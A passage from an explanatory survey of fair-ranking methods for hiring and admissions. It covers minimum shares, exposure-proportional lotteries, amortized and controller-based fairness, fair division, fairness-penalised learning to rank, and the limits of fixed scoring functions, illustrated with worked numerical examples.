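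|---|---|---|
| Equal number | 54% | 77% |
| Half as many | 35% | 67% |
| A quarter as many | never helps | 49% |

A markdown to 80%, as in some earlier examples, is too mild for the rule to help in any of these cases, even though the groups are equally good. With two finalists and equal-sized groups, the two best applicants both come from the majority a quarter of the time, and the rule then removes one of them. Longer shortlists make this less likely. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more.

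In long lists, the best candidates from equally good groups come close to matching the make-up of the pool. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that, if true scores have the same continuous distribution in both groups, the best k candidates include on average

k × group's share of the applicants

members of each group, whatever the shape of the distribution. This suggests requiring the disadvantaged group's share of the applicants in every prefix. They prove that when true scores are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, this rule recovers almost all of the value that a markdown destroys, and that the remaining loss shrinks as the list gets longer. The result holds for the standard attention curve, and the employer doesn't need to know the size of the markdown.

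The gain is largest for selective employers. In the earlier example, where scores are evenly spread and the disadvantaged group's scores are marked down to 80%, sorting excludes that group when there are places for only a tenth of the candidates. An even split then raises the average true score of those selected from 0.90 to 0.95. With places for a fifth of the candidates, an even split raises the average from 0.88 to 0.90.

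### If the groups or the bias differ from the model

These results assume that the groups are equally good. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested the rule on scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, where men averaged 31 points and women 21. They treated these scores as true, simulated marking women's scores down to a half and a quarter, and selected 100 people from pools of 1,000. Minimums up to the women's share of the pool improved the lists, and the best minimums recovered nearly all of the value lost to the markdowns. Without a markdown, a minimum reduced the list's value only slightly unless it was very high.

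Another of their simulations shows that a proportional minimum can be too high even when an exam undervalues women. To correct for the assumed bias, they raised women's scores until their average equalled men's. For 10,000 university places, minimums between 11% and 19% improved the average quality of the students admitted, and 15% was best. Women were a quarter of the test-takers, so a proportional minimum would have admitted weaker students on average than no minimum. The likely reason is that there were few places per applicant and women's scores were less spread out than men's, even after the correction, so fewer women scored high enough to get in.

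The theorems also assume that the bias doesn't change the order within each group. A minimum selects the highest-scoring women, so some of the best women still miss out if the scores undervalue some women more than others. The theorem for long lists covers only evenly spread scores. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi found similar benefits when they simulated selection with citation counts, where a few people are far ahead of the rest, but did not prove a result for such distributions.

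### Treating the symptom

One objection to minimums is that they leave the scores as biased as before, so any other use of the scores is biased too. A biased manager can also interview the required candidates and then reject them, as Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi acknowledge. Some organisations address this by applying the rule to the final choice as well. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) gives appointments to company boards as an example.

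The main reply is that the bias itself is often harder to correct. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi cite evidence that training people to overcome their biases has had limited success. An employer could rescale the interviewers' scores, but would need to know how much they had marked a group down, and an openly prejudiced interviewer could defeat any rescaling by giving one group extremely low scores. A minimum share works in both situations, provided the interviewer still ranks people correctly within each group.

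Geyik and colleagues found re-ranking easier in practice than removing bias from the data or the model. Re-ranking works with any model and comes after other steps that change the list, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company. They regard it as a "fail-safe" to use alongside efforts to improve the model.

A minimum might also reduce the bias itself. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) cites research showing that contact with other groups and evidence against a stereotype weakened people's implicit bias. A hiring panel that repeatedly sees how good minority candidates are may therefore stop marking them down. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the opposite worry, that a rule could help perpetuate the stereotype if it brings weaker candidates to interviews.

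## Sharing attention in proportion to merit

A minimum share counts every place in a prefix equally, although first place brings far more attention than fourth. Other methods divide this attention, or exposure, among the candidates, usually in proportion to their merit. A single fixed order can rarely do this, because the gaps in exposure between places stay the same however close the candidates are in merit. These methods therefore draw the order by lottery or change it from one ranking to the next.

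### Finding the best lottery

Singh and Joachims look for the lottery that is worth most to the user among those that divide exposure fairly. Eight applicants have 40,320 possible orders, too many to give each its own probability. But a candidate's expected exposure depends only on how often they land in each place. Singh and Joachims therefore work with a table that has a row for each candidate and a column for each place. The entry P(i, j) is the probability that candidate i gets place j, so eight applicants need only 64 numbers. The problem is then to choose the table that will

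maximise the sum over all i and j of P(i, j) × merit of i × exposure of place j

under four conditions:

- each row adds up to 1, so every candidate gets a place
- each column adds up to 1, so every place gets a candidate
- no entry is negative
- women's average exposure / women's average merit = men's average exposure / men's average merit

The goal and the conditions are all linear in the entries of P, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A designer can replace the last condition with another linear one, such as equal average exposure.

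With three applicants, one can solve the program by hand. Take c (a man with 12 points), d (a woman with 11) and e (a man with 10). The men average 11 points, the same as d, so d should get the average exposure of the three places, (1 + 0.63 + 0.50)/3 = 0.71. Sorting by score gives her 0.63. The other 1.42 goes to c and e, and the list is worth most if c, the better of the two, gets as much of it as possible. That means leaving e in last place with 0.50, which gives c 0.92. Applicants c and d then share the first two places, and the probability p that d comes first solves

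p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.63 = 0.71

so p is about 0.22. The finished table is

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| d | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The officer still needs orders to draw from. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that every table of this kind is a weighted average of single orders. To find them, one picks an order whose entries in the table are all above zero, here c d e. Its smallest entry is 0.78, so it gets a probability of 0.78. Subtracting 0.78 from each of its entries leaves only the order d c e, which gets the remaining 0.22. Larger tables can take more rounds, but n candidates never need more than (n − 1)² + 1 orders, which is 50 for the eight applicants. In this example, the lottery lowers the list's value to the user by 0.3%.

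For all eight applicants, the best lottery swaps c and d 68% of the time and otherwise keeps the score order. The women's average exposure is then 71% of the men's, exactly in line with their merit. The program selects this lottery because swapping c and d loses half as much ranking quality as swapping e and f for the same gain in the women's exposure. But the same four people are on top in both orders, so f never gets an interview. An employer who uses the standard exposure curve can therefore meet the fairness condition without changing who gets an interview. If the officer instead counts only interviews as exposure (1 for each of the first four places and 0 for the rest), the same program gives f an interview instead of e two times out of three.

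How much value the list loses depends mainly on the fairness condition. Requiring equal exposure reduces the list's value by only 0.4% in the example of the six job seekers, whose relevance is almost the same. Singh and Joachims point out that this condition ignores relevance, so the women would get the same exposure even if their relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. If the men's relevance stayed at about 0.81, the list would then lose more than a fifth of its value.

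Sometimes no lottery meets the condition. If b, with 14 points, and f, with 8, were the only applicants, b should get 1.75 times as much exposure as f, but first place has only 1.58 times the exposure of second. It is also impossible to give each of the eight applicants proportional exposure individually, because applicant o's share would be 0.22 and even last place gets 0.32. Singh and Joachims suggest adding more candidates to the list, which widens the range of available exposures.

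A condition on groups also leaves exposure far out of proportion to merit within each group. In the three-person lottery, c has a fifth more merit than e but gets 84% more exposure. Treating each candidate as a separate group would correct this when the condition can be met.

Recent work such as *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) still uses the table of probabilities. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the program to lists that show only the first k candidates. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) works directly with the candidates' expected exposures, which are far fewer than the entries of the table. Other work, such as *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026), trains a randomised ranking model to meet exposure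 goals.

### Keeping accounts over many rankings

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, start from the same mismatch between attention and relevance, but they correct it over time. They add up the attention each candidate has received over a series of rankings (A) and the relevance the candidate has had in them (R). Both are on a scale where the candidates' figures in one ranking add up to 1, so a fair series gives everyone as much attention as relevance. The measure of failure is

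unfairness = sum over all candidates of |A − R|

A search site does not know which searches will come next. For each new search, the method therefore picks the order that makes unfairness so far as small as possible, subject to a limit on lost quality:

value of the new order's first k places ≥ θ × value of the score order's first k places

At θ = 0 any order is allowed, and at θ = 1 only candidates with equal scores can trade places. Each candidate must get a single place rather than a probability of getting each place, so the problem is an integer program, which is harder to solve than a linear one.

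Suppose many officers rank only two applicants, c and d, one after another, and each officer looks only at first place. Applicant c's relevance is 12/23 and d's is 11/23. Without a quality limit, the two take turns in first place, except that c goes first twice in a row once every 23 rankings. After each set of 23, c has been first 12 times and d 11 times, and unfairness is back to zero. By Biega and colleagues' formula, a list with d on top has 90.2% of the quality of one with c on top, so a quality limit of θ = 0.9 lets the applicants take turns, but a limit of θ = 0.95 keeps c first forever, however much attention d is owed. Biega and colleagues also mention limiting the average loss of quality instead, which would let d go first some of the time.

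They tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston (3,944 listings), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. In one test, they ranked each city's listings by overall rating 20,000 times and assumed that only first place gets attention. When they sorted by rating, unfairness grew by the same amount with every ranking. Without a quality limit, the method stopped this growth, and unfairness came close to zero each time all the listings had been ranked first. Stricter limits left more unfairness. In another test, they rotated among seven ratings, such as cleanliness and location. Even θ = 1 worked very well in this test, because many listings shared the top rating and could trade places without lowering quality. The actual loss of quality was often smaller than the limit allowed.

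These results show that the method works when many candidates are almost equally good and the same ones appear in thousands of rankings. Airbnb ratings meet both conditions unusually well. Even so, a host in Hong Kong might wait for more than 4,500 searches before reaching first place. The attention figures were also assumed, since no guests saw the reordered lists. *What's in a Query* (2025) also adds up attention and relevance over a series of searches, for the same reason, that the two are difficult to match in a single ranking.

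### A controller that corrects shortfalls

Solving a program for every search takes time, and it requires relevance figures that a new site doesn't have yet. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* introduces a simpler method called FairCo, which learns relevance from clicks, corrected for position bias, while it balances exposure between groups. It works like a thermostat, with a correction that grows with the error. For each new ranking, it sorts by

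estimated relevance + λ × shortfall

where

shortfall = number of past rankings × (best-served group's exposure per merit − own group's exposure per merit)

Exposure here is averaged over past rankings. The best-served group has no shortfall, so its members keep their ordinary scores. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. A high value can make the order swing back and forth, and a low one makes the correction slow. The experiments set λ to 0.01.

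If c and d are each a group of one, and their totals are divided by the maximum of 15, their relevance is 0.80 and 0.73. Under the standard attention curve, as long as c is first, c gets 1/0.80 = 1.25 units of exposure per unit of merit and d gets 0.63/0.73 = 0.86, so d's shortfall grows by 0.39 with each ranking. Multiplied by λ, that adds 0.0039 to d's score each time. Their relevance differs by 0.067, so d first overtakes c in the 19th ranking. After that, they trade places regularly, and c is first about 60% of the time, the same odds the linear program would give.

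The accumulated shortfall settles at around 6.7, the level at which d's bonus equals the gap in relevance. The average shortfall per ranking falls toward zero, from 0.067 after 100 rankings to 0.0067 after 1,000. The paper proves more generally that once the relevance estimates have settled, average unfairness shrinks in proportion to 1 / (number of rankings), however unfair the earlier rankings were.

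The researchers first tested FairCo on a simulated news site with 30 left-leaning and right-leaning articles. Sorting by clicks was unfair, and sorting by correctly estimated relevance was only slightly less so. FairCo greatly reduced the unfairness while lowering ranking quality only a little, even when the first users were all right-leaning and gave those articles an early advantage. A version of the linear program did no better and took much longer to compute. The researchers then used film ratings from 10,000 people to rank 100 films by five companies, including Paramount and Warner Bros. FairCo again reduced unfairness with a small loss of quality. But a version that aimed for clicks in proportion to merit could make exposure less fair, so a site has to choose between fair clicks and fair exposure.

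The tests used real film ratings but simulated the clicks with the same attention curve that FairCo assumed, so they show that FairCo reaches its target when the curve is right. A wrong curve would distort both the exposure figures and the relevance estimates.

### Worse off than under a random order

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, argue that nobody has given a good reason why exposure should be proportional to merit rather than, for example, to merit squared. They also show that proportional exposure can leave a candidate worse off than if the site ranked everyone at random.

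Their example has two users and two items, which could be two employers and candidates X and Y. The first employer would find X relevant with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.3. For the second employer, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. Each employer looks only at the candidate ranked first. The total merit is 1.3 for X and 0.7 for Y, so proportional exposure gives X 1.3 of the two first places and Y 0.7. The most valuable way to do this is to always rank X first for the first employer and to rank Y first for the second employer 70% of the time. Y can then expect 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 interested employers. If a coin toss decided who came first in each list, Y could expect 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35.

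| Method | Interested employers for X | For Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by relevance | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Fair division | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Lower relevance hurts Y twice under proportional exposure, because fewer employers see Y and those who do are less likely to be interested. The effect can be extreme in large markets. Saito and Joachims construct a case with n users and n items in which the weakest item gets at most 4n/(n + 1)² of what a random order would give it. With 100 of each, that is less than 4%.

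They propose two conditions from the economic theory of fair division. The first, envy-freeness, means that no candidate would do better with another candidate's places. Proportional exposure fails this test, because X's places would bring Y 0.42 interested employers instead of 0.28. The second is that no candidate does worse than under a random order. To find a suitable lottery, they keep the table of probabilities but maximise the product of the candidates' results instead of the sum. This product is known as Nash welfare. It is zero if any candidate's result is zero, so maximising it ensures that nobody ends up with nothing. In the example, this method shows X to the first employer and Y to the second. Both candidates do better than under a random order, and the total is only slightly lower than under proportional exposure.

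Saito and Joachims prove that the method meets both conditions if only first place counts. If more places count, it meets them approximately, provided every item has enough near-equivalents. In simulations with 100 users and 50 items, they varied how much users agreed on which items were best. When agreement was strongest, 40% of items did at least 10% worse under proportional exposure than under a random order. Sorting by relevance raised that share to 80%. The Nash method reduced it to almost none, but its lists were less useful to users. Compared with proportional exposure, a variant that gives more weight to items with more merit reduced envy by over 40% and value to users by at most about 4%.

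The Nash method works well because users differ, which lets it show each candidate to the employers who want them most. The admissions officer is a single user, and all eight applicants want the same first place. The only envy-free solution is then equal exposure for everyone, so the method produces a random order that ignores the scores. The weighted variant avoids this, but with one user it reduces to exposure in proportion to merit wherever that is possible. Fair division is therefore more useful to a job site with many different employers than to a university with one ranking.

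The number of interested employers is also closer to what candidates care about than the number of views. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) notes that exposure is only a proxy for the income providers eventually earn.

### Should a lottery decide?

Lotteries are a familiar way to allocate scarce goods such as university places. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* bases its own method on the fairness of a lottery, but acknowledges that philosophers dispute the use of lotteries in some situations. One complaint is that a lottery treats people equally only until the draw. If a coin toss decides the order of two equally good candidates, the one placed second gets much less exposure in that ranking.

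García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, defend lotteries even for one-off decisions, such as university admissions. They distinguish between a fair procedure and a fair outcome. When two people want one place, the outcome can't be equal, but a lottery can give them equal chances. A fixed order also puts one of them second, but gives that person no chance of coming first.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) add in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that nobody knows the candidates' true merit. An applicant with a grade average of 3.9 is only slightly more likely to be better than one with 3.8. They consider it highly unfair to always rank the first applicant higher. They propose that a candidate's chance of being placed in the top k should be at least the probability that the candidate belongs there. If the evidence gives one of two applicants a 60% probability of being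 better, that applicant comes first in 60% of randomly drawn rankings. They also allow a weaker version that guarantees only a fraction of that chance, which makes the list more useful.

This argument supports a different lottery from the one proportional exposure requires. If the officer were certain that b deserved 14 points and c 12, Singh and colleagues' rule would always put b first. Proportional exposure would still sometimes put c first, which is harder to justify to b. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest where scores are least reliable.

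Methods that even out attention over many rankings work less well for one-off decisions, because someone who applies only once can't be compensated later. Biega and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, where each author appeared in few rankings and attention took longer to even out. FairCo can balance groups whose members change, but the compensation may then go to people who weren't the ones who lost out. If a different woman had taken d's place in each of the first 19 rankings, the first 18 would have come second and the 19th would have moved up because of their losses. The women's average would improve, but those 18 women would gain nothing. A lottery suits such cases better because it gives all candidates their chance in the ranking they are in.

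Another complaint is that a draw can produce a lopsided list, because Singh and Joachims's condition holds only on average. If the officer tosses a coin between the score order and the alternating order, half the time only one woman gets an interview. The officer can avoid this by drawing only from orders that meet a representation constraint. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) shows how to do so even when the employer has no reliable scores and knows only the order of candidates within each group.

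García-Soriano and Bonchi also restrict the draw to such orders, and then choose the lottery that is best for whoever does worst. Compared with the score order, the alternating order moves c and e down one place each and costs b nothing. If the measure is the average number of places lost, the following lottery shares the burden equally among the three men:

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| b d c f e k l o | 1/2 |
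| c d b f e k l o | 1/3 |
| b d e f c k l o | 1/6 |

Applicants b, c and e now each lose two thirds of a place on average. No lottery that guarantees women half of every prefix, rounded down, can do better for the worst-off of the three. But b, the best applicant, loses first place a third of the time, and c, who has 12 points, misses an interview one time in six. An officer who thinks the strongest candidates should be safe would prefer the alternating order.

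Candidates may also suspect that the employer rigged the draw. García-Soriano and Bonchi suggest publishing all the orders and their probabilities, so that everyone can check their chances, and then drawing one in public. That is practical for an admissions round but hardly for a job site that produces a new list for every search. Recruiters on a job site may also find it confusing if the order changes each time they repeat a search. Singh and Joachims suggest linking the draw to the user's identity, so that each recruiter always sees the same order. Candidates then get their fair share of exposure only if many recruiters run the same search.

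## Training a ranking model to be fair, and the limits of scoring

The minimums and most of the lotteries described so far start from finished scores. In-processing methods instead change how a model learns to score. They build on learning to rank, the use of machine learning to train ranking models. The training data are past searches, each with a list of candidates, their features (such as test marks) and a judgement of how relevant each candidate was. The model computes a score from each candidate's features. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the judgements. A pointwise loss measures the error for each candidate separately, a pairwise loss penalises pairs in the wrong order, and a listwise loss is computed over the whole list. Sorting makes this kind of training difficult because a tiny change in the weights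 usually leaves the order unchanged but occasionally makes two candidates swap places. Many listwise methods therefore use probabilities, which change smoothly.

### Penalising unequal exposure

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, add a fairness penalty to a listwise method called ListNet. Their method, DELTR, first turns the scores into chances of coming first:

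chance of first place = e^score / sum of e^score over all candidates

The ordinary loss L compares these chances with the ones that the training judgements would give. The penalty U compares the groups' average exposure, which here means the chance of first place times a constant:

U = max(0, men's average exposure − women's average exposure)²

total loss = L + γU

A larger γ gives more weight to fairness. The penalty, U, applies only when women get less exposure than men. Otherwise, U is zero and DELTR trains like ListNet.

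Because DELTR counts only the chance of first place, the exposure it calculates depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If a model used the eight applicants' total marks as their scores, b would have an 83% chance of first place and the women's average exposure would be less than 5% of the men's. If the model divided all the totals by 15, the order would stay the same but the women's exposure would rise to 81% of the men's. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by giving everyone more similar scores, without changing the order.

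Zehlike and colleagues compared DELTR with ordinary training, both with and without group membership among the features:

| Task (protected group) | Ordinary training with group membership | Ordinary training without it | DELTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding experts (women) | All women last | Best relevance, almost equal exposure | Close to training without group membership if γ is large |
| Engineering students (women) | High relevance, but women lower than they deserved | Slightly lower relevance, much more exposure | More exposure, at some cost in relevance if γ is large |
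| Engineering students (public schools) | Among the best on both counts | Among the worst on both counts | Same as ordinary training with group membership |
| Law students (women) | Slightly higher relevance, large loss of exposure | Slightly lower relevance, more exposure | Similar relevance to training without group membership if γ is large |
| Law students (Black students) | All Black students last | Best relevance | More exposure, at a cost in relevance |

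How fairness affected relevance depended on how the training data were biased. In the expert search, the researchers had deliberately put male experts above equally good female experts, so correcting the bias also made the lists more accurate. Among the engineering students, those from public schools later got better university grades than private-school students with the same test marks, so a model without data on school type undervalued them. Leaving out group membership was therefore one of the best choices for the expert search and one of the worst for the students, and an employer seldom knows which case applies. DELTR did reasonably well in both.

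The researchers also tried FA\*IR, both to re-rank a trained model's output and to adjust the training lists beforehand. DELTR usually lost less relevance for a similar gain in exposure. Adjusting the training lists was risky. When the target was ten percentage points above women's share of the candidates, the model learned to put women at the top because they were women. These results are weaker evidence about re-ranking in general, since FA\*IR aims for a minimum share, not the best balance between exposure and relevance.

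DELTR's γ is also hard to set. The researchers chose it by comparing the sizes of L and U, and their values ranged from 3,000 to 50 million across the experiments. A manager can understand a rule that women must get 40% of the places, but can't tell what a γ of 50,000 will do without a trial run.

In *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapt the penalty to cases where only the first K candidates get an interview. They count exposure only for candidates who score above the person in place K + 1, and replace this yes-or-no test with a smooth curve so that training still works. Their penalty discourages giving the protected group too much exposure as well as too little.

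### Training a lottery

Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, train a model that draws the order at random. Their method, Fair-PG-Rank, looks for the weights that maximise

average utility − λ × average disparity

where

disparity = max(0, exposure per merit of the group with more merit − exposure per merit of the other group)

Exposure here is an average over all the rankings the model might draw. The penalty applies only when the stronger group gets more exposure than its merit justifies, because the utility term already discourages giving that group too little.

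The model uses a Plackett–Luce lottery, which fills the places from the top. Each remaining candidate's chance of getting the next place is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all remaining candidates. If candidates c, d and e have model scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, their chances of first place are 51%, 31% and 19%. If c comes first, d has a 62% chance of coming second, so the order c d e has a probability of 32%.

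The system can run the same lottery more quickly by adding an independent random number to each score and sorting once. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right and a standard deviation of about 1.28. Multiplying the three scores by ten would make the noise almost irrelevant, and the order would nearly always be c d e. The model can thus learn how random to make the ranking as well as whom to favour.

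Training requires knowing how a small change in the weights would affect the average result. Ten candidates have 3.6 million possible orders, so Singh and Joachims estimate the effect from a small sample, of 10 or 25 orders in their experiments:

estimated gradient = average over the sample of (value of the order − average value) × gradient of log(probability of the order)

A step in this direction makes better-than-average orders more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. Suppose c and d are the only candidates and both start with a model score of 0. The list is worth 12 + 11 × 0.63 = 18.94 with c first and 18.57 with d first. If the sample contains each order once, these values are 0.18 above and below their average. The gradient of the log probability with respect to c's score is 0.5 when c is first and −0.5 when d is first, so the estimated gradient of the list's expected value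 is about 0.09, and training raises c's score. The gradient of the disparity is estimated in a similar way. The disparity penalty starts to lower c's score once c comes first more than about 60% of the time.

Small samples make these estimates noisy. Subtracting the average value, known as a baseline, reduces the noise. Oosterhuis and colleagues found that baselines greatly improved every version of this estimate they tried on two web-search data sets. They also point out that treating the whole order as one action has a weakness, because a good candidate in first place then earns credit for everyone placed below.

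Without the fairness penalty, the method ranked web pages about as well as standard methods. Singh and Joachims then tested the penalty on artificial lists of ten items, of which two on average belonged to a minority. Relevance was the sum of two features, but the researchers replaced the second with zero for every minority item. As λ rose, Fair-PG-Rank relied less on that feature and its rankings became fairer. The researchers also tested re-ranking, by estimating relevance with ordinary regression and passing the estimates to their earlier linear program. The stricter they made the program's fairness condition, the less fair the rankings became, because the program divided exposure according to estimates that undervalued the minority. DELTR had little effect on disparity in this test, but it was designed for a different measure, equal exposure.

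The experiment tested in-processing under best-case conditions, because the training data contained every item's true relevance and only a feature was wrong. If the employers who judged past candidates had undervalued women, Fair-PG-Rank would still use their judgements as the measure of merit and divide exposure accordingly. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) extends this kind of training to biased and noisy feedback.

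### Why no fixed score suits every list

Researchers have often credited in-processing with the best possible balance between fairness and usefulness. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, write that it guarantees that fairness can't be improved without reducing ranking quality. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove that this guarantee can't hold across all rankings if the model scores each candidate separately. Even the best such model may do worse than a method that considers the whole list.

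They measure unfairness by the gap in expected clicks (exposure times relevance):

unfairness = |women's average expected clicks − men's average expected clicks|

trade-off = α × utility − (1 − α) × unfairness

Only utility counts at α = 1, and only fairness counts at α = 0. For the eight applicants, the alternating order beats the score order when α is below 0.81.

Utility is a sum of contributions that each depend only on one candidate's relevance and position, so sorting by relevance maximises it for every list. Unfairness can't be split up this way, because moving a woman up may reduce the gap between men and women in a list where men are ahead but widen it in a list where women are ahead.

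The proof uses candidates who are all equally relevant, so that every order has the same utility and only fairness matters. All the women are identical, and so are all the men. A fixed score must then rank all the women above all the men in every list, or the reverse. Take two lists of three people, with exposures of 1, 0.63 and 0.50 and a relevance of 1 for everyone. The unfairness of each order is:

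| List | Women first | Men first | Lone man or woman in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman, two men | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Two women, one man | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The list with one woman is fairer with the men first, and the list with two women is fairer with the women first. Any fixed score puts one of them in the less fair order. If both lists are equally common, the average unfairness with a fixed score is 0.375. Choosing the fairer of these two orders for each list would reduce this to 0.32, and putting the lone man or woman in the middle would reduce it to 0.12.

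The theorem for fixed scores assumes that attention never increases further down the list, and that the combined attention of first and last place, second and second-last place, and so on is not the same for every pair. Under these conditions, for every α below 1, there is a pool of candidates and a way of drawing lists from it for which every fixed scoring function falls short of the best achievable average trade-off. This holds even if the function is chosen with knowledge of each candidate's true relevance and group, and of how the lists are drawn, so more training data would not close the gap.

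The condition on pairs excludes cases where attention falls by the same amount from each position to the next, but the problem can still occur in those cases. With exposures of 1, 0.5 and 0, unfairness in either list is 0.75 when the lone man or woman is first or last, and zero when that person is in the middle.

For lists of nine equally relevant candidates and the standard attention curve, Singh and colleagues prove a shortfall of at least 0.05 × (1 − α). In their simulation, the shortfall was about six times as large, because the proof compares scoring only with the opposite block order and not with orders that mix the groups. The shortfall shrinks as the groups' relevance diverges, and it disappears when one group is so much more relevant that usefulness alone decides the order.

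### Adding randomness to the score

Singh and colleagues prove the same result for randomised scores, such as those of a Plackett–Luce model, if each candidate's score is drawn independently. Independent draws will sometimes put all the women above all the men, or the reverse, when the opposite order would be fairer. A method that used the same random rankings but swapped the two groups in those cases would be fairer on average and equally useful.

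If everyone in the two three-person lists had the same Plackett–Luce score, every order would be equally likely and the average unfairness would be 0.29. That is better than any fixed score achieves, but much worse than 0.12.

This conclusion depends on measuring unfairness within each ranking drawn and then averaging the results. Fair-PG-Rank instead averages exposure over the draws before measuring unfairness. The random order would then be fair in both lists, because everyone has the same expected exposure, and the counterexample would no longer work. Singh and colleagues prefer to measure each draw separately because a single search shows only one ranking. That suits a vacancy that one recruiter fills from one list, but averaging exposure first makes more sense on a job site where hundreds of recruiters run the same search.

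*Probabilistic Permutation Graph Search* (2022) similarly found that, in practice, Plackett–Luce training worked well for searches repeated many times but left room for improvement when a search occurred only once or a few times. The paper's alternative, which randomizes rankings using the probabilities that one item ranks above another, produced fairer results for single rankings.

Singh and colleagues also tested fixed scores when unfairness is added up over many different searches, so that a gap in one list can offset a gap in another. In an artificial example with α = 0.1, the best fixed score reached a trade-off of 1.18, and a linear program that chose an order for each list reached 1.32. But at α = 0.8 and 0.9, the paper reports slightly lower values for the program than for fixed scores. The program should do at least as well as fixed scores if it found the optimum, so the exact figures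 are doubtful.

### Scoring against re-ranking

To find out how much this matters in practice, Singh and colleagues compared scoring with two simple forms of re-ranking. One, the greedy method, sorts each group by relevance and fills the list from the top. For each place, it compares the best remaining candidate from each group and picks the one that gives the better trade-off so far. It resembles DetGreedy but uses a trade-off instead of quotas. With one woman, two equally relevant men and α = 0, it puts a man first, because his place determines only half of the men's average, while the woman's place determines all of the women's. The woman then comes second, which gives the fairest order.

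The greedy method can make an early choice that leaves no good way to finish the list. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished lists at once (four in these experiments). It extends each list with the best remaining candidate from each group, keeps the four best results, and repeats until the lists are complete. Both methods are fast, whereas checking every order soon becomes impossible.

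The artificial data had five types of document, with relevance from 1 to 5 and alternating group membership. Each search drew eight documents, with repeats allowed. With so few documents and types, it was possible to check all 40,320 orders of each list and all 120 ways a fixed score could order the types. The trained Plackett–Luce model did about as well as the best fixed score, and both were far below the optimum, so poor training doesn't explain the shortfall. The greedy method came close to the optimum when α was above 0.5. Beam search came closer, especially at low α, but still made some poor choices when fairness dominated.

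The researchers then used 4,534 records from COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants that is of doubtful value for testing ranking methods. They treated a defendant's violence-risk score, from 1 to 10, as relevance, and compared African-American and white defendants in lists of ten. When α was below 0.2, beam search combined high utility with low unfairness, while the Plackett–Luce model lost utility as it became fairer. At higher values, beam search did at least as well as the other methods. The greedy method matched it above about 0.5, and all three converged at α = 1, where fairness has no weight.

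The COMPAS comparison may make re-ranking look better than it is. Re-ranking used relevance estimates from gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, while the Plackett–Luce model was linear. Boosted trees can fit relationships that a linear model can't, although Singh and colleagues regard the two as equally expressive. Their test on film ratings suggests that the difference matters. Re-ranking had similar results to Plackett–Luce when it used a linear model of relevance, and did better only with gradient boosting. The artificial data are better evidence for the theorem, because every method tested on them could use the true relevance.

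Re-ranking did better than Plackett–Luce on German credit records, even though its relevance estimates came from a simple logistic regression. The researchers had to add randomness to the order within each group to cope with errors in those estimates.

### Choosing where to intervene

Re-ranking can adapt to the make-up of each list, but it can't correct the relevance estimates it receives, which is why it failed in the test with the missing feature. A designer who doubts the model's inputs should look at training first, while one who trusts the estimates but needs balance in every list will benefit more from re-ranking. The two can also be combined by training a model to estimate relevance as accurately as possible for each group and then re-ranking its output.

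Re-ranking also needs to know each candidate's group when it builds the list. An in-processing method needs this information only for training, provided group membership isn't one of the model's features. Zehlike and colleagues also see a legal advantage in training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had rejected the results of a test on which white firefighters had scored better than Black ones, but it accepted that employers may consider racial impact while designing a test. Zehlike and colleagues argue that in-processing is like designing a test and re-ranking is like rejecting its results.

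The theorems don't cover methods that define fairness as a property of the score itself, for example by requiring that nobody can guess a candidate's group from the score. Singh and colleagues think that training a scoring function may well be enough to reach the best trade-off for those methods. The theorems also assume that each candidate's score depends only on that candidate. A model that also received the number of men and women in the list could at least choose the better block order for each of the three-person lists.

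## When relevance, group labels or attention are known only roughly

The admissions officer in the example knows each applicant's sex and score and uses a standard curve for attention. An employer may have to estimate group membership, relevance and exposure. Some errors in these estimates only make a fairness method less effective, but others can leave the protected group worse off than if the employer had sorted by score.

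### Guessed group labels

Legal and social barriers often keep employers and lenders from asking people about their race or sex, so some guess instead. American lenders and health insurers, for example, estimate race from surnames and addresses.

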